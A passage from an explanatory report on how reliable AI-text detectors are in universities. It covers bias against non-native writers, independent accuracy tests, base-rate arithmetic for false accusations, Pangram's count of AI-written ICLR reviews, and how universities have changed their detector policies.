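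The 18 essays had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, which suggested that the detectors were reacting to a limited vocabulary. The researchers tested this by asking ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' word choices more like a native speaker's. The false-positive rate fell to 12 per cent, so foreign students could reduce their risk of being falsely accused of using AI by having ChatGPT revise their word choices. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays instead, the rate at which detectors flagged them rose to 57 per cent.

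The samples were small, and most of the detectors were built on GPT-2, which was already four years old. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier that July. The results are good evidence that using perplexity to detect AI text is unfair to some writers, but weak evidence of the error rates of a detector on sale in 2026. According to *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), the version of Pangram released in May 2026 wrongly flags non-native writers less often than earlier versions did. But other detectors may still be biased. The University of Waterloo dropped Turnitin's detector in September 2025, and its *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cited two studies from that year that found detectors biased against students whose first language isn't English.

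### Independent tests in 2025 and 2026

Later tests found far fewer false positives. For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of academic papers. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram as well as their own classifiers.

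| Human texts in the test | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,992 everyday passages from before 2020 | Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7%, depending on the model |
| The same | OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| The same | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| 306 abstracts from 2013–15 | Pangram | 0% | 2.6% of abstracts a model wrote from the article |
| The same | GPTZero | 0% | 15.7% |
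| 5,000 abstracts from 2009–18 | Pangram | 0.02% (one abstract) | 6.5–79.8% of rewrites, depending on the model |

Finding no errors in 1,992 passages doesn't prove the error rate is zero. If it were 0.15 per cent, a sample of that size would still contain no errors about one time in 20. Even so, these detectors are much better than those of 2023. For comparison, Jabarian and Imas also tested an open-source detector trained on GPT-2's output, which flagged 95 per cent of the human passages at the same threshold.

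None of these tests used students' coursework or included Turnitin's detector, so they can't show how often ACU's tool was wrong. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) comes closer. It tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays written before ChatGPT and also found very few false positives when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. When "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts also counted, GPTZero's false positive rate was about ten times higher. A university's definition of a flag can therefore matter as much as its choice of detector.

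Short texts are harder for detectors to classify. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false-positive rates of up to 2.5 per cent for Pangram and 3.3 per cent for GPTZero, depending on the type of text. Testing a short reflective answer in a nursing course is therefore riskier than testing a long essay.

Editing causes a different problem. Karr and colleagues asked a model to improve the prose of existing abstracts. Pangram flagged 64 per cent of the improved versions of the older abstracts and 80 per cent of the newer ones, and GPTZero flagged 38 and 49 per cent. The detectors were right that a model had changed the wording. But a student whose lecturer allows language help could get the same flag as one who had the whole essay written. (The request went beyond correcting grammar, so lighter help might trigger fewer flags.)

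The researchers then put all the texts through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to get past detectors. Both detectors then missed at least 96 per cent of the AI text. In the earlier test by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages after a different humanizer, StealthGPT, had rewritten them. Such results can change as new detectors and humanizers are released. The findings of Karr and colleagues suggest that a student who openly polishes an essay with AI is more likely to be flagged than one who generates the essay with AI and pays for a humanizer.

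A detector can also fail as soon as a new language model is released. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a classifier on rewrites by Meta's earlier models. It caught more than 99 per cent of the rewrites by one new version but only 3.8 per cent of those by the next, Muse-Glimmer. Pangram missed four out of five Muse-Glimmer rewrites but caught more than 93 per cent of GPT-5's, so its misses did not simply increase with newer models. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a student did not use AI, even when a high score is good evidence that a model was involved.

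### What share of flagged students are innocent

An investigator can't work out from the false-positive rate alone how likely a flagged student is to be innocent, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all essays that a model wrote.

The share of flagged students who are innocent depends on how many essays a model wrote, as well as on the detector's accuracy. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of AI essays and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones. If a model wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays, the detector flags 900 of those and 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so 9 per cent of the flagged students are innocent. If a model wrote only 100, the same detector flags 90 of those and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so 52 per cent of the flagged students are innocent.

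In general, if *p* is the share of AI essays, *t* the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the innocent share of those flagged is:

*f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*)

The last two rows of the table use the false-positive rate that Nakajima and Mizuno measured for Pangram, and keep the detection rate at 90 per cent.

| Essays a model wrote, out of 10,000 | False-positive rate | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
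|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 900 | About 2 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 90 | About 2 | 2% |

No university knows how common AI misuse is among its students. In November 2026, a senior director at Turnitin wrote that heavy, inappropriate AI use "remains a minority behaviour" (Borek, 2026, *The integrity panic is bigger than the problem*). If she is right, that is reassuring about students, but a larger share of any given detector's flags will be wrong than if such use were common.

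Pangram's *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) measured a false-positive rate of 9.24 per cent for OriginalityAI, a rival vendor's detector, and pointed out that if most documents are written by humans, most of the documents such a tool flags will be too. Jabarian and Imas later measured a rate of 0.1 per cent for OriginalityAI. Different test texts or a newer version of the tool could explain the gap, and either would make an old error rate a poor guide for a university.

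The risk also builds up over a degree. If the errors are independent, a student who writes 30 essays without AI has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false flag at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and a 0.6 per cent chance at a rate of 0.02 per cent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a student whose natural style resembles a model's will be flagged repeatedly.

### Counting AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

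Using the same detectors is easier to justify when the results aren't used to judge individuals. ICLR, a leading AI research conference, publishes the peer reviews of the papers submitted to it. In November 2025, after authors complained of receiving AI-written reviews, Pangram ran its software on all of them. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the software classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated.

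To check for false positives, the company also ran the software on the conference's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT. It labelled none of them fully AI-generated. Even if the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, false positives would add at most 76 to the count among roughly 76,000 reviews, changing the 21 per cent estimate by a tenth of a percentage point. But if ICLR had punished every reviewer on the list, up to 76 of them would have been innocent.

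The larger uncertainty is what the software counts. ICLR let reviewers use AI for spelling and grammar, but having it write the entire review could break the rules. Duarte and colleagues built a detector that analyses a review's ideas as well as its wording. It compares each point the reviewer makes with the points several models make about the same paper, since models tend to raise the same issues and people raise more unusual ones. On a sample of ICLR 2026 reviews, this method classified 5 per cent as fully AI-generated, while EditLens, the model Pangram had used for its count, classified 24 per cent that way.

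The gap could be mostly reviews by people who reached their own judgement and had a model write it up. Or the newer method could be missing reviews by models it was not trained on. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) warns that detectors confuse polished reviews with generated ones, which affects both estimated totals and individual accusations.

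Even the trend depends on the detector. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) set two detectors to flag only 0.1 per cent of 110,080 reviews from before 2023. From ICLR 2025 to ICLR 2027, one flagged a growing share of reviews, while the share flagged by the other barely changed. An estimated total can therefore be wrong by a wide margin, and it is safer than an accusation mainly because a mistake in it doesn't put the blame on one person.

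ICLR responded by reminding reviewers that they had to disclose AI use and were responsible for what they submitted. ICLR left problem cases to the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, according to the blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*. NeurIPS, another leading conference, went further in 2026. It used Pangram to screen every submission to its position paper track and rejected 178 of them (18.4 per cent) without review, Nakajima and Mizuno report.

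### The case for using recent detectors

Supporters of detectors argue that critics are still attacking tools from 2023. In Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?*, Jabarian says that some detectors now work "super well" and that people are bad at spotting AI text on their own. Without a detector, lecturers will still suspect students, and their hunches have no measured error rate. Honest students also lose out when classmates get good marks for generated essays.

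Emi compares Pangram's false-positive rate to that of a DNA or drug test. The independent results give this comparison some support for text that is either wholly human or wholly generated. But drug tests in sport look for banned substances, whereas a detector may flag AI help that the university allows. Even a near-perfect detector could not settle whether a student's use of AI was allowed, which is the question students and lecturers are most likely to argue about.

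Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide what false-positive rate it can accept, then set the detector's threshold to keep the rate below that limit. They call the limit a policy cap and recommend a strict one for education. With a cap of 0.5 per cent, Pangram still detected nearly all the AI text in their test. New York City had no written limit of this kind for its chatbot. A cap would require a university to state how many false accusations it will tolerate. The university would also have to test the detector on its own students' writing from before ChatGPT, since a threshold that works for novels may not work for nursing reports.

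The strongest evidence in favour of detectors covers Pangram, so it does little to support a university's use of a different one. The drafters of the EU's code on marking AI-generated content judged that forensic detectors in general were not yet mature enough for providers to rely on. If Pangram labels a long essay fully AI-generated, a lecturer now has good reason to believe that a model produced much of the wording. That justifies asking the student about it, but not imposing a penalty without further evidence.

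### What a fair procedure needs

The further evidence should not depend on the same feature of the text as the detector. In the example with the lower base rate, 189 essays were flagged, 90 written by a model and 99 by students. Suppose, using invented rates, that one in five AI essays and one in 100 human essays cite a source that doesn't exist. About 18 of the flagged AI essays and one of the human ones would then contain a false citation. About 95 per cent of the students with both a flag and a false citation would therefore have used AI, compared with about 48 per cent of all flagged students.

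A second detector adds much less, because it may make the same mistakes. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 classifiers, each with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and found that 12 per cent of human abstracts were flagged by at least one. Independent errors would have produced 21 per cent, so the errors partly overlapped. Agreement between two detectors is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Trying more detectors until one gives a high score also raises the chance of accusing an innocent student.

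Detectors also contradict each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero and Pangram disagreed on 118 of 1,000 articles. The Straits Times' *Fuss over AI detectors in university assessments is unnecessary* (2026) describes a student at Adelphi University in New York whose essay Turnitin scored as 100 per cent AI-generated and two other detectors rated entirely human. In January 2026 a New York court annulled the finding against him.

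Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, any AI use the student disclosed and the student's own explanation of the work. A conversation about the essay is probably the most useful of these, because a student who wrote it can usually explain why they chose an argument or a source. Drafts can clear a student, but missing drafts prove little, because some people write in one sitting and others may not keep a revision history if they don't know they will need it. When ACU asked for search histories, it wrongly treated a student's failure to produce private records as a reason for suspicion. The university had made the allegation and should have had to support it.

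Students can only reply to evidence they have seen. Turnitin hid its AI score from students, so the university had to pass on the full report. It should also have given them the detector's name, version and error rates on comparable texts. The version matters because vendors replace their products quickly. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the detector that Nakajima and Mizuno were testing that month. A student accused using that detector who appealed in October might have been unable to repeat the check.

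The length of an investigation also matters. ACU told one student that ten weeks was "well within the timeframe allowed" for issuing an infringement, citing a high volume of referrals and too few staff. *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (Curtis and White, 2026) describes how accusations can harm students' wellbeing. A university that can't investigate flags promptly could raise the detector's threshold and refer fewer students. It could also wait for evidence beyond the score before marking a transcript, which would have kept "results withheld" off Madeleine's.

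### What regulators and universities now advise

Turnitin says its score should not be the sole basis for action against a student. Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, likewise allows detectors but not as the only evidence, according to *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Thousands of Australian University Students of Cheating* on the news site Academic Jobs. ACU gave its own staff almost the same advice in 2023, so the advice isn't enough unless someone enforces it.

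The University of Melbourne still uses Turnitin's detector on those terms. In *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, the university argues that much of the criticism concerns poor free tools, and that people wrongly assume a high score leads automatically to an allegation. But the student magazine Farrago interviewed students, tutors and student advocates there and found that the distinction between a flag and evidence is often unclear in practice.

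Other universities have decided to stop using AI detectors. Curtin University announced in *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) that it would disable Turnitin's detector from January 2026. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore will stop using its detector from 2027, according to CNA's *NTU to stop using 'fundamentally unreliable' AI detector from 2027* (2026). Mashabane's *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (2026) found that some South African universities had dropped detectors, one had never adopted them, and many said a detector's result could not be conclusive.

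Some universities are changing their assessments so that they no longer need to detect AI use. The University of New England in Australia switched its detector off in February 2026. It now lets students use AI freely in learning tasks and tests what they know in separate tasks under controlled conditions. The University of Sydney has a similar "two-lane" system. This avoids false accusations based on writing style, but supervised tasks take staff time, and a two-hour exam can't replace a semester-long research project.

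Accusations continued at ACU after it switched off the detector. Lecturers can still refer students they suspect, with "appropriate supporting evidence", and the university has published guides to the features to look for. In September 2025, six months after the switch-off, one student complained online of being accused of using AI to write down a patient's heart rate, and asked how else anyone could have worded it.
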